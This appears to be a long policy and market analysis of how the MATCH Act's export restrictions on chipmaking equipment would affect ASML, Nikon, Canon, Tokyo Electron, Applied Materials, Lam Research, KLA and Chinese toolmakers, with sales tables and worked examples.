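Chinese fabs have a reason to buy immersion machines before a ban. Early purchases would reduce the total sales ASML loses, but make the drop larger when the ban starts. Suppose a fab plans to buy ten machines in 2027 and ten in 2028, and the ban starts at the end of 2027. If the fab buys only the first ten, ASML loses ten sales, and its annual sales to that fab fall from ten to zero. If the fab buys 15 before the ban, ASML loses only five sales, but its annual sales to that fab fall from 15 to zero.

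ASML's managers have played down the idea that customers are stockpiling. In October 2025 Dassen dismissed concerns about it, according to Parameter, but that was months before the bill appeared. In July 2026 he described the Chinese market as "moving in sync" with overall demand, and in October Fouquet cited the construction of new fabs as the explanation.

The sales figures are consistent with Dassen's account but do not prove it. If China bought only €1.2 billion of machines in the first quarter, its spending, including servicing, has to average about €2.5 billion in each of the other three quarters to reach €8.9 billion for the year. That is a big increase after the bill's introduction on 2 April, but ASML's sales to other customers are also rising sharply over the year, and China would account for only about 21% of ASML's sales in those three quarters.

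Other evidence, such as the rush for the NXT:1980i in 2024 and the memory makers' reported stockpiles, suggests that some Chinese companies have been stocking up. If so, they might have bought less from ASML in 2028 even without a ban, and the calculation above would overstate the annual losses for the first few years.

ASML's capacity limits how many extra machines Chinese fabs can buy early. With the factory full, an extra machine for China in early 2027 generally means a later delivery for another customer. ASML would have to weigh a Chinese customer it may soon lose against one in Taiwan or South Korea that will be buying EUV machines for years.

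In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote a letter about ASML's planned shipments of DUV machines. The timing matters to the bill's supporters because a machine delivered before the deadline stays in China, and the substitute would restrict only its servicing. The Commerce Department could try to persuade the Dutch government to hold back licences in the meantime, but Stanciuc reported that the Dutch government opposes the bill, so it has little reason to help.

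### ASML's arguments against the bill

Dassen criticised the bill on 14 October, when ASML published its third-quarter results. According to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026), he said the bill would ban technology that was already 11 years old and that considerable numbers of 3 nm and 4 nm chips were already entering China. He thought it unrealistic to expect such a ban to stop China's progress and warned that it could lead Chinese companies to illegally copy Western technology sooner. He hoped American politicians would come to share this view after the midterm elections in November.

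The argument that the technology is old is weak, because Chinese fabs can still make advanced chips on older immersion machines. Dassen's point about imported chips is stronger, because a country that can buy 3 nm chips abroad loses less when it cannot make 7 nm chips at home. However, the sponsors also want to stop China from building its own chip industry, and importing chips does not help China build one.

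Dassen also told reporters that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to Zhang. This warning is harder to judge. A ban would give Chinese fabs a stronger reason to buy Chinese machines, even if they were worse. But ASML has a lot of money at stake, and Chinese companies are already trying to replace its machines.

Moolenaar thinks selling to China will do ASML more harm in the end. He told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would "inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and then push ASML out of the market. Dassen and Moolenaar both expect ASML to face Chinese competitors, but they disagree about whether a ban would speed up or delay that competition.

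The bill's total cost to ASML depends heavily on how soon competitive Chinese lithography machines arrive. If ASML lost €4.9 billion to €8.5 billion a year from late August 2027 until the bill expired at the end of 2031, it would lose a total of €21 billion to €37 billion, not counting any replacement sales elsewhere. That assumes Chinese fabs would otherwise have kept buying at the 2026 rate. Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology industry group, told Zhang that Chinese lithography machines would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. If he is right, ASML would lose some of those sales even without the MATCH Act.

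## Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron

The MATCH Act would affect Japan's toolmakers very differently. Nikon makes immersion DUV machines, as ASML does, but sells very few, and Canon makes none. Tokyo Electron (TEL) makes no lithography machines, but it probably has the most to lose of the three because about a third of its sales come from China.

### Nikon's sales

Nikon sold no immersion machines anywhere in the year to March 2026. The table shows its unit sales, including refurbished machines (Nikon, 2026). Immersion and ArF dry machines both use a 193 nm argon fluoride (ArF) laser. KrF machines use a 248 nm krypton fluoride laser, and i-line machines use 365 nm light from a mercury lamp.

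| Year to March | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (forecast in May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArF immersion | 4 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ArF dry | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| KrF | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| i-line and similar | 27 | 23 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| **Total** | **45** | **46** | **28** | **27** | **29** |

ASML sold 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nikon weaponizes lower prices to break ASML's lithography monopoly*.

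Nikon reports its lithography sales in its Precision Equipment segment, which also makes machines for flat-panel displays. Nikon's *Consolidated Financial Results for the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2026 (IFRS)* (2026) gives the segment's revenue as ¥167.3 billion (about $1.1 billion), down 17% from the previous year. The segment lost ¥4.6 billion, but would have made a profit of about the same size without write-downs and other one-off items. The group's operating loss of ¥112.4 billion came mostly from metal 3D printing.

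Customers in China provided ¥81.6 billion of the segment's revenue, or 49%. That share is far higher than ASML's, but it is a poor guide to what the bill would cost Nikon because it includes display machines, and the bill would not restrict display factories. Nikon sold more display machines (32) than chip machines. None of the ¥81.6 billion came from immersion machines, because Nikon sold none.

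The bill could have reduced Nikon's sales of other chip machines to the restricted plants that year, as well as its servicing. Nikon does not appear to publish either figure for China. It probably has some immersion machines to service there, since Digital Today reports that China has bought a few from Nikon, though most came from ASML.

Business has improved since March. In May Nikon forecast that the segment would make ¥12 billion on revenue of ¥188 billion in the year to March 2027. Nikon's *Notice Regarding the Revision of the Consolidated Financial Forecast* (2026), issued on 30 October, raised the forecast for group operating profit from ¥11 billion to ¥16.5 billion, partly because the segment had earned more from servicing than expected. Net profit for the half-year to September was ¥10.7 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Nikon Corporation H1 Profit Rises* (2026). The bill would not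 affect the three immersion sales in this year's forecast, because no allied deadline could fall before late summer 2027.

### Ohmura's plan to undercut ASML

Yasuhiro Ohmura became Nikon's chief executive in April 2026 and presented a five-year plan on 8 May. In the published script (Nikon, 2026), he named three areas for investment and called "ArF immersion and digital lithography" the most important. Digital lithography machines print circuits without a mask, and Nikon's first model is for packaging, when manufacturers connect finished chips to each other and to a circuit board. Ohmura wants the Precision Equipment segment to reach ¥290 billion in revenue and ¥33 billion in profit by the year to March 2031.

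Ohmura announced the plan to charge less than ASML in an interview with Nikkei Asia, which Tom's Hardware quotes; the script does not mention it. He said Nikon makes many parts itself, which gives it "an advantage in cost competition", and that talks with several large chipmakers in the US and Asia were "nearing purchase orders".

His claim about costs is hard to reconcile with the May script, in which he partly blamed Nikon's poor results on uncompetitive production costs and delivery times. He was talking about the whole group, so lithography could be an exception. But a company that makes three immersion machines a year has to spread its factory's fixed costs over those three, and would need many more orders before making its own parts became a clear advantage.

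Nikon needs new customers because it has relied heavily on one. Intel once placed 80% of Nikon's ArF orders, according to Tom's Hardware, and has since cut its spending. The May plan describes a substantial fall in business with Nikon's "core US customer", without naming it. Nikon's *Q&A of Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) reports specific requests from several major chipmakers, mainly about its latest immersion machine, the NSR-S636E, and a new dry model.

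The timing is good, because ASML cannot meet demand and may be raising its prices. Hsiao (2026) reported in *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare clash* that the increase could lead to a confrontation with TSMC and hit Chinese chipmakers hardest, because they have the fewest alternatives. Ohmura argues that chipmakers would rather have two suppliers than one, to keep prices down.

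Nikon would not have to take many orders from ASML to meet its target. ASML's advanced immersion machines cost about $82.5 million on average, according to Tom's Hardware. If Nikon charged 20% less, each machine would bring in $66 million, or about ¥10 billion at the exchange rate Nikon uses in its forecasts. Ten more machines a year would provide the whole planned increase of ¥102 billion. That would take Nikon to 13 a year, slightly more than the 11 it sold in the year to March 2024. A couple of large customers, Chinese or not, could order that many.

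But a lower price may not be enough to win those customers. Van Gerven (2026) points out in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* that chipmakers also care about a machine's speed, reliability and overlay, and that Nikon would have to show its machines can work alongside ASML's. Every lens distorts the image slightly differently, so if an ASML machine has printed one layer of a chip, a Nikon machine has to reproduce the ASML machine's distortions closely enough for the next layer to line up.

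Nikon plans to introduce an ASML-compatible immersion machine in the year starting April 2028, Chiang and Wang reported in *Nikon aims to reclaim market share with ASML-compatible ArF immersion lithography system*. The machine will have a new lens and wafer stage, according to Tom's Hardware.

Money is a constraint for Nikon. The whole group spent ¥77 billion on research and development in the year to March 2026, less than a tenth of what ASML spent in 2025. Nikon (2025) admitted that it had gone from cash-rich to having net debt. Jiji Press' *Nikon to Focus Investment on Semiconductor Business* (2026) reports that Ohmura plans to spend ¥360 billion on growth by fiscal 2030, with a large part going to chip lithography. The May plan suggests that this sum also has to pay for digital cinema cameras and metal 3D printers. It allocates up to ¥800 billion over five years, with 90% for growth and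 more than half of that for the three priority areas together. Their share would be at least ¥360 billion if Nikon spends the full amount.

### Would the bill hurt Nikon or help it?

A ban on ASML alone could be a large opportunity for Nikon. China accounted for at least 54% of ASML's immersion sales by value in 2025. If its share of units was similar, Chinese fabs bought about 70 immersion machines that year. Under such a ban, Nikon would be the only foreign company left to supply them with more.

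The bill removes this opportunity by covering all immersion machines, whoever makes them. If Japan refused to adopt matching rules, the US could almost certainly still apply its own rules to Nikon's machines because of the chips inside them. At most, Nikon might get a few months of extra sales if the Dutch acted early and Japan waited until the deadline. Even then, it could not replace much of what ASML sells, because it would have few machines ready to ship.

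Nikon's direct losses would also be small at first, since it has so little immersion business. They could grow if Ohmura's plan worked. The new ASML-compatible machine is due in April 2028 at the earliest, and if the bill became law at the end of 2026, it would stay in force until the end of 2031. Nikon therefore could not sell the machine to most Chinese-owned fabs for almost four years after its launch, when it would be trying to spread the development costs over as many sales as possible.

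The larger risk for Nikon may be outside China. Its sales pitch depends partly on ASML being sold out. If ASML could no longer supply Chinese-owned fabs, it could use that capacity to supply the American and Asian chipmakers Nikon is courting. A fab that already uses ASML machines would probably choose another ASML machine if it did not have to wait, unless Nikon offered a very large discount.

How much this matters depends on the AI boom. If demand from other customers stayed so high that ASML was sold out even without China, Nikon could still find buyers. If demand fell, ASML would have a lot of spare capacity and could afford to cut prices for longer than Nikon.

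Nikon could also face cheaper competition later if a ban led Chinese companies to develop their own immersion machines faster. That would be especially awkward because Nikon is itself trying to win customers on price. It has already faced Chinese competition in 3D printing. The May plan cites the emergence of Chinese manufacturers as one reason that business fell short of expectations, which led to a ¥90.6 billion write-down.

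Overall, the bill would probably hurt Nikon slightly. Nikon would lose little now, but it would lose a possible market and gain nothing obvious in return.

### Canon

Canon is much less exposed, partly because chipmaking equipment is a small part of its business. Group sales rose 4% to ¥3.43 trillion in the first nine months of 2026, with growth coming mainly from cameras, according to 日本時事新聞's *キヤノン1〜9月期、純利益12％増の2464億円 医療機器の部材不足で通期予想下げ* (2026). The industrial unit, which includes chipmaking equipment, had sales of about ¥360 billion in 2025, according to FACTA's *絶対王者ASMLの牙城を崩すキヤノン* (2026). That is about 8% of the group's annualized 2026 sales.

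Canon's machines are also too coarse for the bill's countrywide control on lithography, which applies only to machines that can print features of 45 nm or smaller. FACTA describes Canon's machines as mainly older types, which in practice means KrF and i-line. Under the resolution formula in the export rules, even a dry lens with the theoretical maximum numerical aperture of 1 could print features no smaller than 62 nm with KrF light or 91 nm with i-line light.

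The countrywide control could cover one Canon product, the nanoimprint lithography machine, which the company has spent about ten years developing. The machine presses a patterned mould into liquid resist on the wafer and then hardens the resist with ultraviolet light. Because it does not use a lens to form the pattern, it can produce much finer features than Canon's other machines. Every House version of the bill covers category 3B001, which includes imprint machines that can make features of 45 nm or less, so Canon would face at least a presumption of denial if it tried to sell one to a Chinese-owned fab.

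Restricting nanoimprint sales to China would reduce Canon's current sales only a little because the technology is still new, but FACTA calls nanoimprint the test of whether Canon can make its next big advance. Canon wants its industrial unit's sales to reach ¥600 billion by 2030, and losing the Chinese market for nanoimprint machines could make that harder.

The restrictions could still apply to Canon's ordinary machines at the restricted plants. Advanced chips have many coarse layers, which a fab can print with a KrF or i-line machine. If CXMT wanted one for a restricted DRAM plant, Canon would need a licence and would probably not get it. Repairs to Canon machines already at such a plant would need a licence too, unless Japan used the gap that the June text leaves for ordinary machines.

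The MATCH Act would probably not affect Canon's packaging machines in most cases. FACTA's *凋落「ニコン」が縮小均衡路線* (2026) describes Canon as ahead of Nikon in equipment for advanced packaging, which is important for AI chips. Packaging machines print much coarser lines than those inside a chip, and a packaging company would normally be outside the bill's list of restricted plants, though a packaging line inside a restricted plant would be covered.

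Canon does not appear to publish its sales of chip machines to China, but a rough calculation suggests the damage would be limited. If China accounted for half of the industrial unit's sales, and a third of that went to restricted plants, Canon would lose ¥60 billion a year by being unable to sell to those plants, or a little over 1% of group sales. This estimate is probably too high, because the unit also sells products other than chipmaking equipment.

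### Tokyo Electron's dependence on China

TEL has no large camera business to offset lost chip equipment sales. China provided 34.1% of its sales in the year to March 2026, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026), compared with the 20% that ASML expects for 2026. TEL sells furnaces for heating wafers, as well as tracks and tools for etching, deposition and cleaning.

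Very few of these sales would come under the ban on immersion DUV, but the ban would affect TEL indirectly. A fab normally connects a track to each lithography machine, so a Chinese fab that could not buy a new immersion machine would not need a track for it. It would also need fewer etching and deposition tools, especially if it had planned to use multiple patterning. TEL could recover some of the lost sales if ASML sold the machines elsewhere, because the other buyers would need tracks and etching tools too. Chinese fabs with lithography machines in storage might also continue to buy tools for them.

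### What TEL gained in April

The bill as introduced would have stopped TEL from selling cryogenic etching tools to any Chinese-owned fab. These tools matter most for NAND, which stacks memory cells in hundreds of layers. The fab has to etch deep, narrow holes through the whole stack. At normal temperatures, the etching gases also etch the sides of the holes, making them wider in some places than others. Cooling the wafer slows this reaction while charged particles continue to cut downwards.

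Lam Research and TEL both make cryogenic etching tools, and Freifeld reported that the sponsors had dropped the countrywide restriction on these tools by 16 April. TEL may therefore be able to keep selling them to ordinary Chinese fabs. But the substitute still restricts the plants of YMTC, China's main NAND maker, and Samsung's existing fabs in China were exempt even under the first version. TEL may therefore have regained few customers for cryogenic etching.

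TEL probably gained more from two less noticed changes. The substitute dropped many ordinary deposition and etching tools from the countrywide control, and it exempted most plants that make older chips for Hua Hong and Huawei from the wider restrictions. A single new Chinese fab can buy several kinds of tools from TEL, so keeping access to ordinary fabs is valuable to the company.

These gains are not secure, because the agencies could put cryogenic etching tools back on the list in their 90-day review.

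### What TEL could still lose

TEL's main risk now is losing SMIC, CXMT and YMTC as customers for almost everything it makes. TEL does not appear to publish its sales to each of them, so the table shows the sales at risk if a quarter or half of its Chinese sales went to restricted plants. It also estimates how much of this would be servicing. TEL earned ¥626 billion from parts, maintenance and modifications in the year to March 2026, according to TrendForce, and the table assumes that China's share of this was the same as its share of total sales.

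| Share of TEL's Chinese sales that goes to restricted plants | Share of TEL's total sales at risk | Servicing and parts included in this |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 9% | ¥53 billion |
| Half | 17% | ¥107 billion |

The higher case is plausible. Chinese companies that the US had restricted by February 2025 provided 19% of ASML and TEL's combined revenue in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The substitute lists fewer companies, so the loss under it would probably be lower. The loss would depend heavily on whether the restriction applied to all of SMIC's plants or only its advanced ones, which is unclear from the text.

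TEL might keep much of the servicing revenue, because the substitute lets the authorities grant licences. If they refused, TEL would lose the advantage over American companies that it has had at advanced Chinese fabs since October 2022. It would also lose follow-up business as well as repair work, since engineers who look after a tool every week are well placed to sell upgrades for it.

TEL may find it harder than ASML to win back lost sales. Chinese fabs have already replaced many foreign etching and deposition tools with domestic ones but still have no good substitute for ASML's immersion machines. If the bill became law and expired after five years, a Chinese memory maker might return to ASML because it still needed better lithography machines. It would have less reason to return to TEL if it had spent those years improving its production with Chinese etching tools.

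### The industry's public response

Nikon, Canon and TEL do not appear to have taken public positions on the bill. In its May business outlook, published a month after the bill was introduced, Nikon discussed demand for AI chips and display panels but did not mention export controls. ASML's finance chief, by contrast, has openly criticised the bill.

The Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan does not seem to have commented either. TrendForce reports that in July the association forecast that sales of Japanese-made chipmaking equipment would rise 26% to ¥6.55 trillion in fiscal 2026 and another 13% to ¥7.40 trillion in fiscal 2027, mainly because of demand for AI processors and memory.

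TEL would probably not lose its restricted Chinese customers until fiscal 2027, which starts in April 2027. The association expects the industry's sales to grow by 13% that year. If TEL's sales would otherwise grow at the same rate, a full year without those customers would leave its sales about 3% higher than the year before in the table's lower case and about 6% lower in the higher case.

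## Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned about $19 billion in China in 2025, almost a third of their combined revenue, and the MATCH Act would put some of that at risk. Its sponsors present the bill as help for American toolmakers, which face stricter rules on sales to China than TEL or ASML. The April version could have cost the three companies far more than they gained. The later House versions would put much less revenue at risk, because they mostly extend to foreign companies the limits that the three already face.

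### How much they sell in China

Tom's Hardware gives the $19 billion figure without a breakdown. It matches the sum of the three companies' figures for their fiscal years, which end in October for Applied and in June for Lam and KLA.

| | China sales, fiscal 2025 | Share of revenue | A recent quarter | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $8.5 billion | 30% | $2.5 billion (to July 2026) | 28% |
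| Lam Research | $6.2 billion | 34% | $2.9 billion (to September 2026) | 35% |
| KLA | $4.0 billion | 33% | $0.8 billion (to March 2026) | 24% |
| **Total** | **$18.8 billion** | **32%** | | |

Applied's annual figure adds $6.57 billion for the first nine months, from Applied Materials' *Form 10-Q* (2026), to 29% of the $6.8 billion it earned in the fourth quarter. Asianet Newsable reported the 29% share. Chief executive Gary Dickerson gave a lower figure of 28% for the year, but he was referring only to systems and services, according to MarketBeat (2025). KLA's annual figure is from edgar.tools' *SEGMENT REPORTING AND GEOGRAPHIC INFORMATION*, and Lam's is the sum of four quarters in OpenCapital's *China — Revenue* (2026).

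The quarterly figures for calendar 2025 add up to $7.5 billion for Lam and $4.0 billion for KLA. Adding Applied's fiscal-year figure brings the total to about $20 billion. Tom's Hardware also reports that direct shipments from the US to China fell 34%. The total and the decline can both be correct because Applied and Lam build many of their tools in Southeast Asia.

Applied and KLA count sales by the location of the customer's plant, so their figures for China include sales to the Chinese fabs of Samsung and other foreign chipmakers. The bill would largely exempt those fabs.

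China provided 34% of Lam's revenue in the March 2026 quarter, according to Lam Research (2026), then 26% in the June quarter and 35% in the September quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026). Zacks' *Will LRCX's China Revenue Drop Below 30% Hurt 2026 Growth Outlook?* reported that Lam had expected China's share to be below 30% for the year. The share for the first nine months was about 32%. For the full-year share to be below 30%, China would have to provide no more than about a quarter of the $8.6 billion in revenue that Lam forecast for the December quarter.

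The $830 million figure for KLA's March quarter comes from OpenCapital. KLA (2026) reported total revenue of $3.4 billion. KLA's managers expect China's share to settle in the mid-20 percent range, according to the Henry Fund (2026), a student-run investment fund at the University of Iowa.

A fall in China's share of a company's sales does not necessarily mean that the company is losing Chinese orders. China's share of Applied's sales dropped from 35% to 28% between the July quarters of 2025 and 2026, but Applied's sales in China fell by only 2%, while its sales in the United States doubled.

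### Orders lost to foreign rivals

Lam and Applied both tell investors that US rules help their competitors. Lam wrote in its October 2026 filing that licensing requirements had reduced its Chinese revenue and exposed it to more foreign competition, EconoTimes reports, but Lam did not name any rival that benefited. Applied warns that the rules make its products less competitive "relative to local and global competitors". Companies have legal reasons to disclose every risk they can think of, so these warnings are weak evidence of how many orders the two have lost.

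According to TrendForce, Dickerson has said that US restrictions closed about 10% of the Chinese market to Applied in fiscal 2024 and more than twice that in fiscal 2025, while foreign rivals could still supply customers there. If the closed part was 20% and Applied would have sold as well there as in the other 80%, the restrictions cost it about $2.1 billion in sales in fiscal 2025 ($8.5 billion × 20/80). Applied probably lost less than that to foreign rivals, since some of those orders would have gone to Chinese toolmakers.

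TEL's 2024 sales of $1.23 billion to Chinese companies on US restricted lists provide a rough check. TEL cannot have taken more than that from the three American companies at listed customers, and it probably took less, because its sales include tracks, which none of the three makes. TEL could also have won orders at advanced fabs that were not on a list, and other foreign suppliers such as Kokusai Electric and ASM International may have gained too.

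ASML sold more to these companies than TEL did, but few of its sales can have replaced sales by American toolmakers, because it competes with them only in inspection and measurement.

The September 2025 rule on companies at least half-owned by listed ones, which the allies did not match, also gives an idea of what stricter American controls can cost. Parameter reported that new restrictions held up $110 million of Applied's shipments in one quarter, until the government temporarily reversed them after a meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping. Applied had expected them to cost $600 million in fiscal 2026, and Lam made the same estimate for calendar 2026. Because the government delayed the rule, the two companies probably lost much less than the combined $1.2 billion. Applied's sales in China rose by 2% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026.

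American companies also bear more of the legal risk. Applied took a $253 million charge in fiscal 2026 to settle a case about its compliance with export controls.

### What equal rules would change

Under equal rules, TEL would lose orders at restricted fabs, but Applied and Lam would not gain them because they still could not sell there. The fabs would buy Chinese tools or go without. Any benefit to the American companies would be indirect.

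The MATCH Act could leave TEL with less money for research and less experience of working with advanced Chinese production lines. Over several years, that could help Lam and Applied compete with it in Taiwan and South Korea. At first, though, competition might get harder. If TEL lost a large part of its Chinese business, it would have tools to sell and a strong reason to offer discounts to customers elsewhere.

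The American companies might also win more orders from Chinese fabs that they can still supply. An etching tool can last well over a decade and needs parts throughout. A Chinese fab choosing between Lam and TEL today has to consider that the US government could cut off Lam's parts and engineers, while TEL's would probably keep coming. If Japan adopted American rules, TEL would no longer be the safer choice.

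This could be worth a significant amount, but nobody seems to have estimated how much. The same reasoning also favours Chinese toolmakers, whose engineers would keep servicing tools whatever the US government decided. Equal rules could therefore help Lam compete against TEL while both lose business to Chinese companies.

### What the three companies could lose

The April bill would have imposed many new limits on American as well as foreign companies, especially on ordinary deposition and etching tools and on sales to Hua Hong's and Huawei's older fabs. If the three companies had lost half their Chinese sales as a result, their revenue would have fallen by $9.4 billion a year, or 16%, far more than they could plausibly have gained from equal rules.

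The substitute removed most of these new limits. US companies already need a licence to sell most of the tools it covers countrywide, so its main direct costs to them would be in four areas:

- **Older SMIC fabs.** BIS has often approved licences to supply SMIC with ordinary tools. Under the broad reading of the substitute, every SMIC plant would face a presumption of denial.
- **Plants that make older chips for CXMT and YMTC.** The same ambiguity applies to these, though both companies mostly make advanced memory.
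- **Tools that the agencies add.** The 90-day review could restore countrywide controls on etching and deposition equipment.
- **Servicing in ordinary fabs.** A US company would need a licence to repair a chokepoint tool that it had legally sold to a Chinese fab making older chips.

Applied's services division, which also sells parts and factory software, took in $5.0 billion in the nine months to July 2026, according to the company's filing. If China provided 28% of that, as it did for the whole company, the division brings in roughly $1.9 billion a year there. The new licence requirement would affect only part of this, because much of the work is on ordinary tools or at foreign-owned fabs. The agencies could also still approve applications.

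The ban on immersion machines would also reduce the three American companies' sales indirectly, as it would TEL's, because Chinese fabs with fewer lithography machines would need fewer other tools. If those fabs bought a tenth less from the three companies, they would lose about $1.9 billion a year in sales, though they could recover some of that if ASML sold the machines to other customers.

Tom's Hardware warns that the bill would make restrictions on American sales harder to undo, since only Congress could relax them. The problem would be limited because all three House versions expire after five years, but until then American companies would lose the chance to persuade BIS to relax the rules.

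The companies can afford some losses at the moment. Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026) reported that Applied's revenue rose by 53% to $10.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026. That $3.6 billion increase exceeded Applied's sales to China in the July quarter. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026) put Lam's September-quarter revenue at $8.2 billion and attributed its growth to demand for AI chips.

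A long ban would matter more if AI spending fell. At Applied's average gross margin, its sales to China in the nine months to July 2026 produced about $3.3 billion of gross profit, slightly more than the $3.1 billion it spent on research and development. No House version of the bill would end all of those sales.

### American parts in Chinese tools

The bill would also affect American component makers. Companies such as MKS and Advanced Energy make power supplies and other equipment for etching and deposition tools, and Chinese toolmakers need similar parts. Every House version restricts sales to Chinese toolmakers' plants. Under the substitute, an American company would need a licence to ship a power supply to a Chinese company building an etching tool, and the agencies would presume against granting it.

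BIS already restricts many of these sales, so the bill would mainly affect those that are still legal. No public estimate of their value appears to exist. Component makers would also lose sales if Applied and Lam, which are much larger customers, sold fewer tools in China and needed fewer parts.

A Chinese competitor that cannot buy good power supplies may build worse etching tools, which would help Lam and Applied at fabs that can choose their suppliers freely. The restriction could therefore reduce sales for American component suppliers while protecting American toolmakers.

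### Two etching orders

The MATCH Act's effect on a company such as Lam depends on which fab is buying. Suppose two Chinese fabs each order 20 ordinary etching tools at $5 million per tool. The prices and market shares in this example are invented.

One order comes from a YMTC plant making NAND with more than 128 layers. Lam would need a US licence and would almost certainly not get one. TEL can sell the tools as long as they are not on Japan's control list. TEL wins $60 million of the order, and Chinese toolmakers win the other $40 million.

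The other order comes from a Hua Hong plant that makes older chips for cars. BIS has not restricted the plant, so Lam can compete and wins $50 million of it. TEL gets $30 million and Chinese companies get $20 million.

| Sales from the two orders | Today | April bill | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam, advanced fab | None | None | None |
| TEL, advanced fab | $60 million | None | None |
| Lam, older fab | $50 million | None | $50 million |
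| TEL, older fab | $30 million | None | $30 million |
| **Lam, total** | **$50 million** | **None** | **$50 million** |
| **TEL, total** | **$90 million** | **None** | **$30 million** |

The April bill stops both companies from selling anything. Under the substitute, Lam sells no more than it does today but moves from well behind TEL to ahead of it. Lam might sell a little more if Hua Hong stopped seeing TEL as the safer supplier. But if the agencies added this type of etching tool to the chokepoint list, Lam would lose the $50 million too.

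If SMIC owned the older fab, Lam would already need a licence, and it might get one today but perhaps not under the substitute. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that the sponsors want to stop such sales because SMIC could later move the tools to an advanced fab.

### Lobbying and the April changes

US toolmakers have long complained that allied rules are weaker than American ones. According to Freifeld, they still argued in April 2026 that they were competing on unequal terms, despite some progress with the Dutch and Japanese. But the first version of the bill alarmed the industry in the US as well as abroad. One expert told Freifeld that the bill had become a "runaway train" that combined pressure on allies with new restrictions on everybody.

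These complaints are compatible, because a company that cannot sell to SMIC's advanced fabs wants TEL barred from selling there too, but does not want to lose its own sales to Hua Hong. The April bill included both changes.

The substitute is much closer to what US toolmakers probably want. The sponsors eased the limits on cryogenic etching and older fabs and added some protection for American companies, but kept the restriction on immersion machines, which no American company makes.

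This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that American companies had some influence. TEL gained from several of the same changes, and ASML gained from the softer rule on servicing. The cryogenic change may also help Lam less than it seems. Tom's Hardware points out that existing US rules already restrict these tools at advanced fabs, the plants most likely to need them.

Neither Applied, Lam and KLA nor SEMI, the trade body for companies that supply equipment and materials to chipmakers, appear to have published positions on the bill. Lobbying records would reveal little about their positions, because US law requires companies to report which bills they lobbied on but not what they asked for. Tom's Hardware predicted in April that toolmakers with large Chinese sales would lobby hard against the bill, but gave no evidence that they had done so.

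The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business group, has given the MATCH Act little visible support. Its October *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), sent to the leaders of both armed services committees, highlighted six areas of the defence bill that the Chamber supported, including cybersecurity and the Export-Import Bank, but not the MATCH Act. The Chamber also backed language on organised retail crime from the Senate manager's amendment, which reportedly also contained the MATCH Act. The first changes it requested concerned limits on share buybacks and government rights to contractors' data rather than chip exports.

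### The supporters' answer

The sponsors argue that the controls already hurt American companies while foreign ones profit from them. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) describes allied companies as "backfilling U.S. tools", meaning they sell to customers whom American companies cannot supply. In the same announcement, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly says the US has borne the economic and political burden of the controls while leaving foreign suppliers room to "free ride".

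TEL's sales to restricted companies and Dickerson's estimate support this complaint. But taking business away from TEL benefits American companies only if it later improves their own position, and the sponsors do not estimate that benefit.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, expects the bill to ensure that the next decade of growth in chipmaking happens in the US and allied countries instead of China, according to the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner. American toolmakers could then make up for lost sales in China by selling the equipment to fabs elsewhere.

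This is most plausible for memory chips. If CXMT and YMTC expanded more slowly, Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron could build more capacity and would need American tools to do it. John Mannion, a Democratic cosponsor whose New York district includes the site of a planned Micron complex, also emphasises American memory production. The argument is weaker for older chips, because Chinese fabs make many of them cheaply for Chinese customers. Foreign companies might not want to build replacement fabs for a low-margin business, and China's existing fabs could keep supplying most of the market.

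Chris McGuire, the former White House official, argues that the bill would protect America's long-term position in toolmaking as well as chips. He says in the sponsors' announcements that China has used gaps in the controls to buy "hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of advanced tools". The three American companies had $18.8 billion in sales there in fiscal 2025, so a total that large would have to cover several years of sales from all the main suppliers and include many ordinary tools for older fabs.

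McGuire's strategic point does not depend on that figure. If China would replace American tools as soon as it could, selling to it now may help create future competitors, and giving up some of those sales could be worthwhile. But the American companies could also lose the revenue without slowing their competitors, because a Chinese fab that cannot buy from Lam becomes a guaranteed customer for a Chinese toolmaker.

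The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, supports the bill for a different reason. It argues that controls on chipmaking tools help the US keep its lead in AI computing power, and that gaps in those controls put the lead at risk. On that view, the bill could be worth passing even if Applied, Lam and KLA lost money. The institute and McGuire both endorsed the bill when its sponsors announced it on 2 April, before the sponsors removed many of the restrictions that would have cost American companies the most.

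## Chinese toolmakers and China's response

The MATCH Act would hurt China's own toolmakers by cutting them off from foreign parts, but it would also help them by stopping foreign rivals from selling to some of their best customers. The main Chinese toolmakers are Naura, which makes etching, deposition, cleaning and several other kinds of tools; AMEC, which specialises in etching and deposition; and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which makes lithography machines.

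American suppliers already face many limits on sales to Chinese toolmakers, so the bill would affect Japanese and European suppliers more. If Japan adopted matching rules, a Japanese company would need a licence to sell Naura a valve for an etching tool, and would probably not get one.

The sponsors' April changes made the bill worse for Naura and AMEC. The revised bill would let foreign rivals keep selling ordinary etching and deposition tools to many fabs that make older chips, but it would still limit parts.

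Chinese toolmakers also could not fill every gap at once. AMEC has already scheduled deliveries into the first half of 2027, according to Yicai's *半导体设备企业三季报* (2026), so a fab that lost TEL as a supplier would have to wait behind existing orders.
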